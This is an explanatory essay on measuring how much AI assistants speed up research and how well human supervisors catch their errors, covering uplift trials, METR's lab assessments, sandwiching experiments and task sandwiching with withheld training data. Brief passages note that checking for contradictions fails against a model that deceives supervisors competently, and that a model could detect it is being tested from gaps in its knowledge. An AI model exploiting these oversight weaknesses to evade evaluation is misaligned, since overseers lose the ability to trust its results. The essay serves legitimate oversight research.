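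Everyone in this pilot had an AI model, so nobody had reason to refuse to avoid working by hand. Counting only active human time also helps with the problem of waiting for agents. But the pilot measures what people gain by switching from one model to another. To estimate the gain over working without AI, an evaluator would also have to know how much Opus 4.6 helps. The task also has a single number to improve, the running time, whereas the agents in the shadow evaluations failed mostly at deciding what was worth doing. METR published the pilot as a research note, which received less review than its full papers.

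### Randomising people instead of tasks

The evaluator can also randomize by person, so that each participant uses AI for every task or for none. Participants then have less reason to withhold particular tasks, but those who most dislike working without AI have even more reason not to take part. METR also points out that this design is worse at detecting an effect. In a trial with eight people per group, two or three unusually fast workers in one group could hide a 20% time saving.

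If an organisation can't give a new assistant to all its staff at once, it can randomise who gets it first and compare the two groups until everyone has it. This may avoid the need to ask anyone to give up AI. One specialist interviewed for *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) thought that researchers use such staged releases too little. The comparison is no longer fair, though, if managers instead give early access to their most enthusiastic teams.

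### What else can go wrong in a trial

Paskov and colleagues spoke to 16 people who had run uplift studies in fields including biology, cybersecurity, education and software. Several of the problems they describe would remain even if every participant submitted every task.

The evaluator has to decide what "without AI" means. Ordinary search engines and code editors now include AI, so the evaluator must either forbid tools that everyone uses or accept a comparison group that gets some help from AI. Becker and colleagues allowed search engines in both conditions and forbade other generative AI in the no-AI condition. A study that also took away search engines would probably find a bigger benefit from the same assistant.

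People in the comparison group may also use AI anyway, which is much easier than getting an experimental drug in a medical trial. Becker and colleagues found three cases of this in 54 screen recordings. The interviewees suggested monitoring, restricted laptops, and an amnesty after the study so that participants can admit to using AI and the evaluator can exclude their data.

The assistant may change during the study. One interviewee noticed that a model refused more requests after an update, although its name was the same. If an update reaches everyone at once, the comparison is still fair, but the result covers more than one version of the assistant. If some people finish before the update and others after it, the groups may not have used the same assistant. The developer can prevent this by guaranteeing access to a fixed version, which outside evaluators can't arrange by themselves.

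The measured speedup also depends on participants' skill and expectations. A novice may gain little from an assistant at first and much more after six months of practice, so an evaluator should measure experience with the assistant and balance it between the groups. Participants always know whether they are using AI, and those who expect it to help may work differently. The evaluator can still hide which participants used AI from the people who grade the work.

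These changes make it hard to compare trials over time. Between METR's two trials, the models improved, the developers gained experience, and the pay fell. Returning developers went from 19% slower with AI to 18% faster, but better models may be only part of the reason.

### Asking people how much they gain

Surveys cost less than trials and don't require anyone to work without AI. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April, including 71 researchers and 129 academics and PhD students. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. When METR asked in three different ways how much more *valuable* their work had become, the median answers were only 1.4 to 2 times.

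The gap is not necessarily a mistake, because people choose different tasks when they have AI. Suppose a scientist works 40 hours a week. She spends 30 of them on her usual research, which AI doesn't speed up, and the other ten using AI to build interactive charts that would take 90 hours by hand. The same work would have taken 120 hours without AI, so she is three times as fast. But if the charts are worth only as much to her project as 20 hours of her usual research, her week's work is worth 50 hours of that research, or 1.25 times what she would have produced without AI. If she had spent all 40 hours on her usual research, AI would not have sped her up at all.

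In *Task Substitution and Uplift*, METR calls these three quantities uplift on new tasks, uplift in value and uplift on old tasks. The same problem affects estimates based on logs. In another project, METR used 5,305 records of its own technical staff working with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to look for an upper bound on the gain. A record may show that an agent did ten hours of work in one hour, but not whether anyone would have spent those ten hours without the agent.

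The answers about value may still be too high. METR examined seven people who claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the questions. It could inspect the public output of two of them, and was confident that both had overstated their gains. METR's own employees reported the smallest gains of any group, perhaps because they remembered the first trial. The sample was also unrepresentative, and only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied. For companies that want to track their own progress, METR recommends asking about value and surveying managers or productivity specialists rather than the staff who do the technical work.

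### Counting what people produce

Field studies use records of people's work rather than their impressions. IT Brew's *Do AI coding tools actually make developers more productive?* describes research from MIT and the Wharton School on more than 100,000 developers who use GitHub, a site for sharing code. Agents that edit code alongside the developer increased lines of code by 741% and pull requests (proposed changes to a project) by 65%, but software releases by only 20%. The researchers attributed this gap to "human bottlenecks" in the later stages. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* also reports a large increase in code but a smaller one in new software.

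The largest of the three figures is nearly 40 times the smallest. In research, the equivalent of lines of code might be the number of experiments run or drafts written, and the equivalent of a release might be a finding that others can use. Releases are closer to what people want from software, although counting them doesn't measure the software's quality.

Scientists can be observed in the same way. EAIRA, a method from Argonne National Laboratory in the United States for evaluating AI research assistants, combines exam questions and controlled experiments with "field-style" studies of researchers using language models in their own work. The field studies can show which tasks scientists give to an assistant and where it fails, but they have no comparison group, so they can't show how long the work would have taken without it.

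### What the laboratories measure

AI companies have the most detailed records of researchers working with AI, and the strongest interest in what the records appear to show. Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, tried to work out how much more research this represents. He used a standard economic formula in which research output Y depends on the amount of code c and the amount of everything else e, such as thinking and writing:

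Y = c^β × e^(1−β),

where β is the share of time researchers spent coding before AI. If code output grows by a factor M and everything else stays the same, research output grows by M^β. With M = 8 and β = 0.5, the gain is √8, or about 2.8 times.

The formula assumes a certain ease of substitution between coding and other work, so Kwa also tried versions where one can replace the other more or less easily. The estimate stayed between 2.75 and 2.91 over a wide range of these assumptions. If coding can't replace other work, AI must have made coding enormously faster for researchers to produce eight times the code, and they have gained a lot of free time. If coding can replace other work, researchers have moved more of their hours into it, so a smaller coding speed-up explains the same amount of code.

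The result depends much more on β, which Kwa keeps at 0.5, though he says he is unsure of it. The gain is 1.9 times with β at 0.3 and 4.3 times with β at 0.7. The result also depends on a line of code being worth as much as before. In METR's first trial, developers wrote very roughly 1.8 times as many lines for a task when they could use AI. If the same is true at Anthropic, the eightfold increase shrinks to 4.4 times, and a version of the model in which AI helps less with the most important code gives a gain of 1.8 to 2.1 times. Kwa's best guess is about 2.5 times, and he notes that others at METR disagree.

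This estimate is for the output of individual researchers. A laboratory's progress also depends on computing power, which AI assistance doesn't automatically increase. On one estimate that Kwa uses, a 2.8-fold gain per researcher would speed up progress by about 1.8 times. This helps reconcile his figure with Anthropic's statement in April 2026 that AI had produced "well short of" a doubling in its pace. In March 2026, Anthropic's staff had reported a median fourfold gain in their own output.

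In September 2026 Anthropic also published an R&D Automation Index, which estimates the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads" under human supervision. The share rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. The index doesn't measure speed-up directly, but if people used to do that 26% themselves and it now took them no time, the rest would take 74% of the old time, a speed-up of 1.35 times. The true effect could be smaller, because people still supervise Claude and some of the work may be new. It could also be larger, because Claude helps with work that it doesn't lead.

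OpenAI counts completed tasks instead. In *Research acceleration*, a September 2026 post, it said that by its own measurements it had built an "automated research intern", a system that, under human direction, can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*, people still had to intervene in over half of the agents' successful tasks lasting four to eight hours. These success rates measure what agents can finish, but the time saved also depends on how long people spend directing them, checking results and dealing with failures.

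Outsiders have had some access to these records. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 in September, METR (2026) assessed whether AI was "dramatically" accelerating the company's research, and Anthropic could review and edit the published summary. METR then investigated much more deeply for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It saw internal test scores, staff surveys and data on computing power, and held about 15 interviews. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, quotes the main findings in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models on a combined index of benchmarks had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Overall, METR judged that the models' abilities on well-specified tasks were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and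 October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3.

This approach measures the pace of the whole company, so the result isn't distorted if people wrote longer code or chose less useful tasks. It is hard to tell how much of the change is due to AI, because there is no version of Anthropic without AI to compare against. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It thought that AI probably accounted for most of the acceleration, but that other causes had also played a large part in late 2025. Readers can check little of this reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

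## Running a sandwiching experiment with human supervisors

An uplift trial measures how quickly people finish their work, but not how many of the assistant's mistakes they accept. To count those mistakes, an evaluator needs questions with known answers and supervisors who don't know those answers. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) developed a procedure for this from Cotra's 2021 proposal and tried a simplified version. Scalable oversight means supervising models in ways that should keep working once the models know more than their supervisors. The paper's model was far weaker than today's, but later studies still use its experimental design.

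### Supervisors first, experts last

The roles are the same as in Cotra's proposal. Weak supervisors can't reliably do the task or check the model's work. The model has most of the necessary knowledge but doesn't reliably apply it when simply asked. Experts provide the reference.

The supervisors work in what Bowman and colleagues call the inner loop. They try different ways of using or training the model, such as asking the same question several times in different words, or having two copies of the model argue for opposite answers (a technique called debate). They are not allowed to consult the experts or anything the experts have already written. They stop when they are convinced the model is doing the task well. This decision is part of the test, because a team doing real research also has to decide for itself when it has checked enough.

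The experts look at the model's work only after this, and they compare it with what the same model does under their own careful supervision. In the outer loop, the researchers use this comparison to improve the technique and run the inner loop again. Finally, they judge whether any technique of the kind they are studying is good enough and, if none is, how often such techniques fail and how harmful the failures would be. The aim is a technique that works on the first attempt, since no expert will be there to correct it in real use.

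### Testing the task in a pilot

A task has to meet several conditions before the experiment can show anything, and an evaluator can check each of them on a small sample:

- *The expert reference is trustworthy.* Two experts answer the same questions separately, and the evaluator sees how often they agree.
- *The supervisors do badly on their own.* A few of them try the questions without the model, under the time limit that the real experiment will use.
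- *The model knows things that the supervisors don't.* The evaluator tests the model alone with several kinds of prompt and, if possible, fine-tunes it on some expert answers to see how well it can do.
- *Better supervision could improve the result.* If the model's first answers already match the experts', there is nothing left to measure. If the model does badly even after training on expert answers, it probably can't do the task, and good supervision won't help much.

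A pilot also reveals faults in the questions. Bowman and colleagues found recurring formatting errors in one of their question sets, and the set's maintainers fixed the most systematic ones before the main experiment.

Research tasks often fail the condition about the expert reference. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) points out that when people break a fuzzy task into smaller parts, some of the parts are still matters of judgement on which experts disagree. One example is how much a particular experiment matters for deciding whether a model is scheming. Errors in the reference distort the score. Suppose the experts are right on 90% of a set of yes-or-no questions. A perfect supervisor would then score only 90% against them. A supervisor who is right 75% of the time, and whose errors are unrelated to the experts', would score

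0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 70%.

If the supervisor and the experts make the same mistakes, the score is too high instead.

Some problems are too broad for any one expert. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) describes how to estimate a model's accuracy from people who can only rule out a wrong answer. Suppose each question has four options, and a specialist rules out one of the three wrong ones at random. When the model answers wrongly, there is a one-in-three chance that the specialist ruled out its answer. So if specialists rule out the model's answer on 10% of the questions, the model is wrong on about 30% of them. In practice, specialists rule out options within their own field, so the choice may not be random.

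### The experiment of 2022

Bowman and colleagues used two sets of multiple-choice questions. MMLU consists largely of practice questions for school, university and professional exams, many of which need specialist knowledge. QuALITY tests how well people understand a short story of about 5,000 words. Reading a story usually takes 15 to 30 minutes, but participants had only five, so they had to rely on the model.

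Five people worked on each question set. Each person answered 100 questions while chatting with a 52-billion-parameter model that Anthropic had trained as a helpful assistant, and then a different 100 without it. They could reset the conversation whenever they suspected the model was defending an earlier mistake. They chose an answer to each question and rated their confidence on a five-point scale. The results exclude one person from each group.

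| | MMLU | QuALITY with time limit |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| People alone, group vote | 66.0% | 50.0% |
| Model alone, plain question | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model alone, best prompting | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| People with the model, group vote | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

In the best prompting method, the model wrote out its reasoning 20 times, and the researchers used a separate scoring model to select one version as the basis for the answer. People using the model still scored about ten percentage points higher than this method on both question sets.

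According to their notes, participants learned to trust the model on facts in MMLU but not on arithmetic or long chains of reasoning. Many asked for definitions before showing it the whole question, because seeing its answer early could bias them. They also asked about each option separately, as a true-or-false question in a fresh conversation, and looked for contradictions. On QuALITY, they asked for quotations and searched the story to check that they were real. A researcher could check an assistant's citations in the same way, but QuALITY participants had the complete source.

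### What the shortcuts do to the result

Bowman and colleagues describe their experiment as a relaxed version of sandwiching and list its departures from the full design. Some of these probably made the participants look better than they were, and others worse.

The software showed participants the correct answer after each question. This let them learn which ways of questioning the model worked, and they didn't have to decide for themselves when a method was reliable enough. Bowman and colleagues found little sign of learning, since accuracy with the model rose by only 0.7% on average between the first and second halves. But someone who learned to distrust the model's arithmetic within the first ten questions would have benefited in both halves, so this comparison would miss most of the gain. Letting people practise on a different task, as the researchers planned to do next, avoids the problem.

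Participants could only talk to the model, not train it further or examine its internal activity, so the experiment may understate what weak supervisors can achieve with better tools. This restriction is quite realistic for evaluating a research assistant, though, because most research teams also use the model as supplied.

The experiment used answer keys instead of experts. This made scoring easy, but it restricted the experiment to questions with a single clear answer, and nobody measured how well experts would have done with the same model. The 90% for MMLU is an estimate of how a committee of experts would score, and the 93.5% for QuALITY comes from people who had no time limit. Multiple-choice questions are also common on the web, so the model's training had probably prepared it better for them than for a new research problem.

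The two people left out scored 84% on MMLU and 89% on QuALITY without the model. They beat the model's best result, so they weren't weak supervisors, and Bowman and colleagues had a good reason to exclude them. With them included, the average for people alone would have been about 62.6% on MMLU and 56.7% on QuALITY. The benefit of the model would probably have looked smaller, because someone who already scores 84% has less to gain. An evaluator can screen candidates on separate questions and fix the cut-off in advance to avoid deciding whom to exclude after seeing the results.

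### Performance gap recovered

To compare experiments, evaluators often calculate how much of the distance between a weak baseline and the expert reference a method covers:

performance gap recovered = (result − baseline) ÷ (expert reference − baseline).

A value of 0 means that the method did no better than the baseline, and a value of 1 means that it matched the experts. A negative value means that it made things worse. For MMLU, with people alone as the baseline, the calculation is

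(75.4 − 57.2) ÷ (90 − 57.2) = 0.55.

With the best result for the model alone as the baseline, it is

(75.4 − 65.6) ÷ (90 − 65.6) = 0.40.

For QuALITY, the two figures are 0.63 and 0.37. The supervisors covered more than half of the gap on both question sets when the baseline is people alone, with the larger share on QuALITY. When the baseline is the model, they covered well under half on both, and slightly more on MMLU.

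A team deciding whether to use an assistant at all should compare its results with a baseline of people working alone. If it wants to know whether its checking helps, it should compare them with the results of accepting whatever the model says.

The evaluator also has to try hard to get good answers from the model alone. On MMLU, the model scored 57.2% when the researchers asked each question plainly, which happened to be the same score as people alone. With that baseline, the gap recovered would again be 0.55. Better prompting of the same model raises the baseline and lowers the gap recovered to 0.40, although the supervisors' answers haven't changed.

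The expert reference matters just as much. If experts supervising this model could have got it to only 80%, the weak supervisors' 75.4% would close 0.80 of the gap between people alone and experts. Each score also comes from only 100 questions, and chance in the choice of questions could move a score of 75.4% by as much as 8.5 points in either direction. In the worst case, the share of the gap recovered above the best model result could then be anywhere from 0.05 to 0.75, although averaging over four people narrows this range somewhat.

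The measure also becomes unstable when the model is nearly as good as the experts. If the model scores 88% alone and the experts score 90%, one more correct answer in 100 raises the gap recovered by 0.5. Evaluators should therefore publish the scores along with the gap recovered.

### Confident wrong answers

Access to the model raised participants' average confidence from 54% to 80% on MMLU and from 38% to 75% on QuALITY. Some of this increase was justified, because they also got more answers right. But the extra confidence did little to separate right answers from wrong ones.

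The group vote reached the highest possible confidence, 99%, on 84 of the 100 MMLU questions. Only 81% of those answers were correct, and the roughly 16 wrong ones made up about three-quarters of the group's 22 mistakes. On QuALITY, the group made about 11 of its 14 mistakes with the same confidence. A research team that rechecked only the findings it felt unsure of would have missed most of these errors.

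The way Bowman and colleagues combined the votes probably made this worse. They multiplied the probabilities that the four people gave to each option, which treats the four opinions as independent. If four people each give the same option 60% and divide the rest equally among the other three options, multiplying and rescaling to a total of 100% gives that option over 99%. But all four had consulted the same model, and if it had misled one of them, it could easily have misled the others. The same would be true of four researchers who ask the same assistant about a result and then vote.

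Bowman and colleagues also saw individual participants confidently accept false claims that sounded plausible, because the participants knew too little about the subject to check them.

### Deferring to the model without checking it

People can do better with a model than either does alone without catching any of its errors. Suppose a person knows the answers to 40 of 100 questions with four options each and guesses the rest, which gives a score of 55%. Suppose a model gets 65% right. If the person answers the 40 questions they know and copies the model on the other 60, they can expect

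40 + 60 × 0.65 = 79

correct answers. The three scores in this invented example, 55%, 65% and 79%, are close to the MMLU results. It is slightly too optimistic, because a model will usually do worse than its average on questions that people find hard. But it shows that the experiment could have produced its main result with no real supervision at all.

*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) found some evidence that this had happened. It reanalysed the conversations from the 2022 experiment and found that people sent an average of 4.5 messages on the MMLU questions they got right and 5.6 on those they got wrong. A repeat of the experiment gave a similar result. There was no such relationship on QuALITY. The MMLU pattern is consistent with people answering for themselves when they knew the answer and deferring when they didn't, but it could also arise if people talked longer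 about harder questions.

If participants did mostly defer, the good result won't last as models improve, because there will be fewer questions that the person can answer and the model can't. Recchia and colleagues therefore ran a new experiment with questions that participants were unlikely to know anything about, on contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Each of the 192 participants got four two-option questions and chatted with GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model. The researchers had asked the model the questions directly beforehand, and it had answered exactly three of each participant's four correctly. Participants also received written advice based on the methods that had seemed to work in 2022.

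The supervisors scored 55% before talking to the model and 71% afterwards, but the model alone scored 75%. If the expert reference is 100%, the fraction of the gap recovered is 0.36 with the supervisors alone as the baseline and −0.16 with the model alone as the baseline. Whether the experiment counts as a success therefore depends on the choice of baseline.

The overall score doesn't distinguish between mistakes that participants failed to correct and mistakes that they introduced. Across the whole experiment, the model's original answer was wrong in 192 cases and right in 576. Participants ended up with the correct answer in 72 of the 192. Their final accuracy of 71% implies that they also gave the wrong answer in roughly 100 of the 576, so they introduced more mistakes than they corrected.

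Even the 72 successes weren't all due to good supervision. In 20 of them, the model had switched to the correct answer. In 40, participants got it to contradict itself, or pieced the answer together by asking in different ways. Looking for contradictions won't work on a model that is consistently wrong, or on one that deceives its supervisors competently.

Half the participants first read the model's arguments for both options. This group was more accurate when the model's original answer was wrong, but the benefit was too small to show up clearly in the overall score. The finding also came from an analysis the researchers hadn't planned.

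Recchia and colleagues cite an earlier review of 106 experiments that found something similar. People working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two did alone. This typically happened when the AI alone was better than the person. The review found no clear effect either way in the studies from 2022 and 2023.

### When looking things up makes people more wrong

One remedy is to give supervisors more time and let them check the model against other sources, which Recchia and colleagues tried in a second experiment. They hired 106 freelancers, who each worked through 48 two-option questions on similar subjects over several weeks. The participants gave a first opinion, read an answer written by GPT-4 and then searched the web for about 20 minutes. They knew that the AI was usually but not always right. It was right on 75% of the questions.

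After their research, participants were more confident in the AI's answer, even when it was wrong. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour information that fits one's existing beliefs. An incorrect answer usually contains many correct statements, and someone who verifies a few of them may come to trust the conclusion too, although the mistake is elsewhere. A researcher who confirms that an assistant's cited papers exist and its code runs can make the same error.

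Half of the participants also received six suggestions from GPT-4 about what to look up, but this didn't help. Those participants scored 73%, compared with 74% for the others. Experts thought only about 40% of the suggestions were likely to help, which may be part of the reason. Later in the experiment, the researchers paid a $15 bonus for each correct answer, but participants still became more confident in wrong answers.

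A separate group of ten people did the same research without seeing any AI answer and also averaged 73%, but their scores varied much more. Two scored about 90% and 88%, better than all 106 people who had seen the AI's answers, and two scored 50% and 58%. The people who saw the AI's answers mostly stayed close to its 75%. This suggests that seeing the answer may help some weak participants and hold back some strong ones, but the group was small and the experimenters hadn't assigned people to it at random.

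Hiding the model's answer until supervisors have tried the question may help. Bowman and colleagues cite earlier research in which teams did worse when they saw the AI's answer and reasoning first. But the freelancers recorded an opinion before they saw the AI's answer, and that didn't protect them. In real research, hiding the answer may not help because people can often predict it. For example, a safety team that asks whether a model is trustworthy may expect the answer to be yes because the model has been right about so much else.

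### Supervisors who can't say what they want

All these experiments used clear questions. With an open task, people may also fail to tell the model what they need, and then even a flawless answer to their request is of little use. Zhou, Xi and colleagues (2026) studied this problem with website specifications in *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight*. The weak supervisor starts with a vague request, such as one for a recipe-sharing site, and the model has to produce a professional requirements document.

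Their system breaks the job into a tree of small decisions. At each one, the user picks or ranks options, or says they don't know or don't care, and the system uses the reply to choose the next question. The researchers built target documents from real websites and split each into separate requirements. The score is the share of these requirements that the finished document satisfies.

| Model writing the document | Coding tool, no conversation | Ordinary conversation | Tree of decisions |
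|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.481 | 0.503 | 0.670 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.597 | 0.565 | 0.618 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.464 | 0.359 | 0.554 |

Zhou and colleagues report an improvement of up to 54%, from 0.359 to 0.554 with Gemini. But Gemini did better with no conversation than with an ordinary one. Compared with that stronger baseline, the improvement is 19%. With Claude, it is only about 4%.

These results come from 37 cases in which one language model played the user and another did the grading. There is much less evidence from human supervisors. One non-expert tried the system on ten cases, and the scores rose as the conversation went on. Zhou and colleagues say non-experts can produce "expert-level" documents this way, but the main comparison includes no expert-supervised documents, and the best average still left a third of the requirements unmet.

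The supervisor's position also differs from a scientist's. The simulated user had the full target document and only needed help communicating it. A scientist with an open question may be able to describe a good experiment but has no known answer to check the result against. The tree of decisions might therefore help a research team write better instructions for an assistant, but the study gives no evidence that it would help the team judge the findings.

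### Finding out what produced a good score

A team of weak supervisors can score well because the model was good, because the supervisors knew more than the evaluator thought, or because the technique worked. Even the supervisors' own account of what they did may not show which explanation is right. In workshops described in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), researchers asked people to oversee an AI that graded tests, and most began by grading all the tests themselves and comparing their marks with the AI's. If supervisors in a sandwiching experiment do the same, their score depends mainly on their own ability at the task and won't indicate how well they would supervise work they can't do themselves.

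The evaluator can separate these explanations by adding groups to the experiment and assigning both people and questions to them at random:

- People without the model show how much the supervisors already know.
- The model alone, with the best prompting the evaluator can find, shows what a team would get by accepting every answer.
- People who see the model's answer but get no special technique show how well ordinary judgement works.
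- People who use the technique show whether it adds anything to ordinary judgement.
- Experts who use the same model show how much better the supervision could be.

Random assignment of questions matters here, as in an uplift trial. In the 2022 experiment, participants answered different questions with and without the model. For every group that sees the model's answers, the evaluator should also report separately how often people accept a wrong answer and how often they reject a right one.

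The hardest baseline for a technique to beat is simply showing people the model's answer. Some experiments have found that debate helps supervisors more than advice from a single model, but that adviser argued for the wrong answer half the time. A supervisor who always agreed with it would score only 50%, whereas always agreeing with a good model gives a high score. When Recchia and colleagues published their results in 2025, they knew of no public test in which a technique had helped human supervisors do better than supervisors who saw which answer a modern frontier model chose.

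## Choosing a substitute field with known answers

As Roger objected in *Protocol evaluations*, nobody can say exactly how weak the supervisors in a sandwiching experiment should be. Experimenters can't match the supervisors' weakness to that of alignment researchers, because nobody knows how far those researchers fall short of the knowledge they need.

He adds that if laypeople checked by experts are a poor model of experts checked by nobody, the AI may also behave differently in the two cases. In 2024 he thought the flaw did little harm yet, because the models in these experiments were much weaker than the ones people worried about. For stronger models, he proposes keeping skilled supervisors but moving them to another field, where other people already have the answers. He calls this *task sandwiching* and credits the original ideas to Ryan Greenblatt and Buck Shlegeris.

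### The string theory example

String theory is a branch of physics that describes particles as tiny vibrating strings. Physicists have worked on it for decades, so its literature can serve as an answer key. To test a protocol meant for alignment research, a developer would take three steps:

1. Remove string theory from the model's training data.
2. Apply the training process planned for alignment research, but with string theory as the subject. The people involved should know as much string theory as the best alignment researchers know about alignment, which Roger thinks is not much.
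3. Use the withheld literature to check whether the AI really helped.

For the last step, an evaluator could count how many of the team's conclusions agree with the literature and how many contradict it. The number of contradictions shows how often the team accepted a wrong answer, something the team can't find out in its real work.

The model, the training process and the participants' skill stay the same as in the real project. Physicists have studied string theory for decades, so string theorists know more than the participants, and the evaluator doesn't have to pick weak participants.

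This realism takes money and time. Roger wants developers to test the same model they are about to use, but they have to remove the text before they train it. They must therefore choose the field before the main training run, or pay for a second run and test a different model. Capable researchers also have to spend time on physics. If the protocol would need six months to produce anything useful in alignment, the test may need six months too, so task sandwiching loses much of the speed that makes sandwiching attractive. A shorter test is more likely to miss rare failures.

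### How much to remove

*Unlearning as Ablation* (Yang, 2025) proposes removing a single scientific result from a model and asking the model to derive it again. The evaluator would have to remove the result's "forget-closure", which includes paraphrases, intermediate steps and any chain of reasoning that leads to the result. Deleting every document that mentions string theory, for example, wouldn't be enough to remove string theory from a model. One of Yang's examples is a well-known algorithm for searching text. After removing its code and all explanations of it, the evaluator would ask the model for an efficient search method and run the answer against hidden tests. The paper reports no experiments.

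The closure of a whole field is much harder to define. String theory, for example, shares a lot of mathematics with other subjects. If the developer keeps that mathematics, the model has clues to the withheld results, but removing it leaves the model with less background for string theory than it would have for alignment.

The training data should still include some of the substitute field, because an alignment assistant is trained on existing alignment research and lacks only what nobody has discovered yet. To imitate this, a developer could keep early string theory in the training data and withhold the later work, but would also have to remove later textbooks and reviews.

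### Filtering the training data

Most evidence on removal comes from safety research on keeping dangerous knowledge out of models. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch without text on certain areas of biology. Their stricter filter dropped documents containing at least two terms from a blocklist, about 8.4% of the documents in the main phase of training. A more selective version passed suspicious documents to a small classifier, which used less than 1% of the training compute. The filtered models did badly on the removed topics, with no observed loss of unrelated abilities.

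However, these models could still use the missing information when someone supplied it in the prompt, so an assistant with web access could find it with one search. Because alignment researchers would want their assistant to have a search tool, the evaluator has to provide one that covers only a filtered library. The evaluator also has to keep the human participants from seeing the withheld papers.

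Filtering whole documents can also miss stray sentences. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-2, which picked up some basic French from short phrases in English documents. Rathi and Radford removed medicine from the training data of models with up to 1.8 billion parameters by filtering individual tokens (words or pieces of words). The largest filtered models scored about as well as chance on two medical exams. An unfiltered model could match the best-filtered one at predicting medical text with about 1/7,000 of the training compute, but needed about 1/30 when the researchers filtered whole documents instead.

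The filtered models could no longer answer medical questions, but a simple classifier using their internal activity could still tell medical text from other text almost as well as before. A model might therefore recognize the test from the gap in its knowledge, because string theory would be the one large subject it knew nothing about. Roger expects powerful models to notice they are in a sandwiching experiment regardless.

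### What the rest of the data teaches

Low exam scores can understate how much a model has worked out from related material. In *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, Marosi and Antal (2026) trained chess models only on games without check (an attack on the king that the player must answer). When shown the first check in a new game, these models gave the reply actually played the top rank among the legal moves in 65–68% of games, compared with 68–71% for normally trained models.

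Another model's training data included games with checks, but the model was never trained to predict the replies. It put 48% of its probability on moves that ignored the check, compared with 2% for a normally trained model. An evaluator who asked such a model for a move would think it had learned little about check, while one who gave it a list of legal replies to choose from would find it nearly as good as the normally trained model. Someone testing whether knowledge of string theory is gone from a model should therefore use both open-ended and multiple-choice questions.

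Marosi and Antal also give a formula for how a leak combines with what a model learns elsewhere. Let f be the share of a skill's training signal that remains, and τ the support from the rest of the data, relative to what the skill's own examples add. At the same general level of progress,

odds of a correct answer after filtering ÷ odds without filtering = (f + τ) ÷ (1 + τ),

where the odds are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. In the chess models, τ fell from about 0.15 to about 0.015 as the models improved. Suppose an unfiltered model would choose a legal reply to check 95% of the time, which is odds of 19 to 1. The formula then gives:

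| Support from other data | Nothing leaks (f = 0) | 3% leaks (f = 0.03) |
|---|---|---|
| τ = 0.15 | 71% | 75% |
| τ = 0.015 | 22% | 46% |

The same 3% leak doubles a stronger model's score but hardly affects a weaker model's, because most of the weaker model's remaining score comes from other data. The formula fitted chess closely but was far off for several other skills, so these numbers aren't reliable for string theory. They still show why a filter that seems good enough on a small model may not be good enough on a large one.

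### Getting the knowledge back

When Marosi and Antal restored the missing training signal, their chess models learned the skill with less than 1% of the data that an untrained model needs, or 3.1–7.5% counting some preparatory training. The models needed 2.4 to 16 times as much data to learn an arbitrary rule of equal difficulty as to learn the real one, so they had already learned something specific to the real rule. A model with 7 billion parameters also quickly regained Rust, a programming language that the researchers had filtered almost entirely out of its training data.

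O'Brien and colleagues seem to have found the opposite, since their models resisted up to 300 million tokens of retraining on the missing biology. But that is only about 0.05% of the 550 billion tokens in the original training. Marosi and Antal say that Rathi and Radford's models could regain their medical ability with less than 0.2% of the original amount of training.

Easy relearning is a weakness for a safety team, but it could be useful in task sandwiching, because a developer could train the main model without string theory, run the test and then restore the subject with little effort. *DETER* (2026) describes a way to prevent relearning by actively suppressing what a model learns about a field during training, which made the field substantially harder to relearn than filtering alone did. An evaluator may want to avoid such methods, because nobody suppresses what the real assistant learns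 about alignment, and a model that resists learning string theory could make the protocol look worse than it is.

The developer could also make the finished model forget a field, which researchers call *unlearning*. This would avoid a new training run, but Yang cites several studies in which a little fine-tuning or clever prompting brought the "forgotten" material back. Rathi and Radford tested RMU, a leading unlearning method. After RMU, their largest model needed only one-thirteenth as many tokens to regain its medical ability as it did after they removed medical tokens from training, but two-thirds as many as after document filtering.

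The protocol includes training on string theory, which could revive knowledge the model already had. The assistant would then improve quickly, and the evaluator may wrongly credit the supervisors. To check for this, the evaluator can first give a copy of the model some routine training in the field and see whether withheld results appear. The evaluator should also test neighbouring subjects. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025), for example, removed biology from a small model trained on Wikipedia and tested medicine, chemistry and earth science separately from general knowledge.

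### Stopping the clock

A developer can also remove everything written after a certain date, rather than a subject, and ask the model to rediscover what came next. The model then has roughly the background that researchers had at the time. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a 13-billion-parameter model trained on English text from before 1931. Despite filtering, the model had learned some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. An earlier version had learned about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency and New Deal laws.

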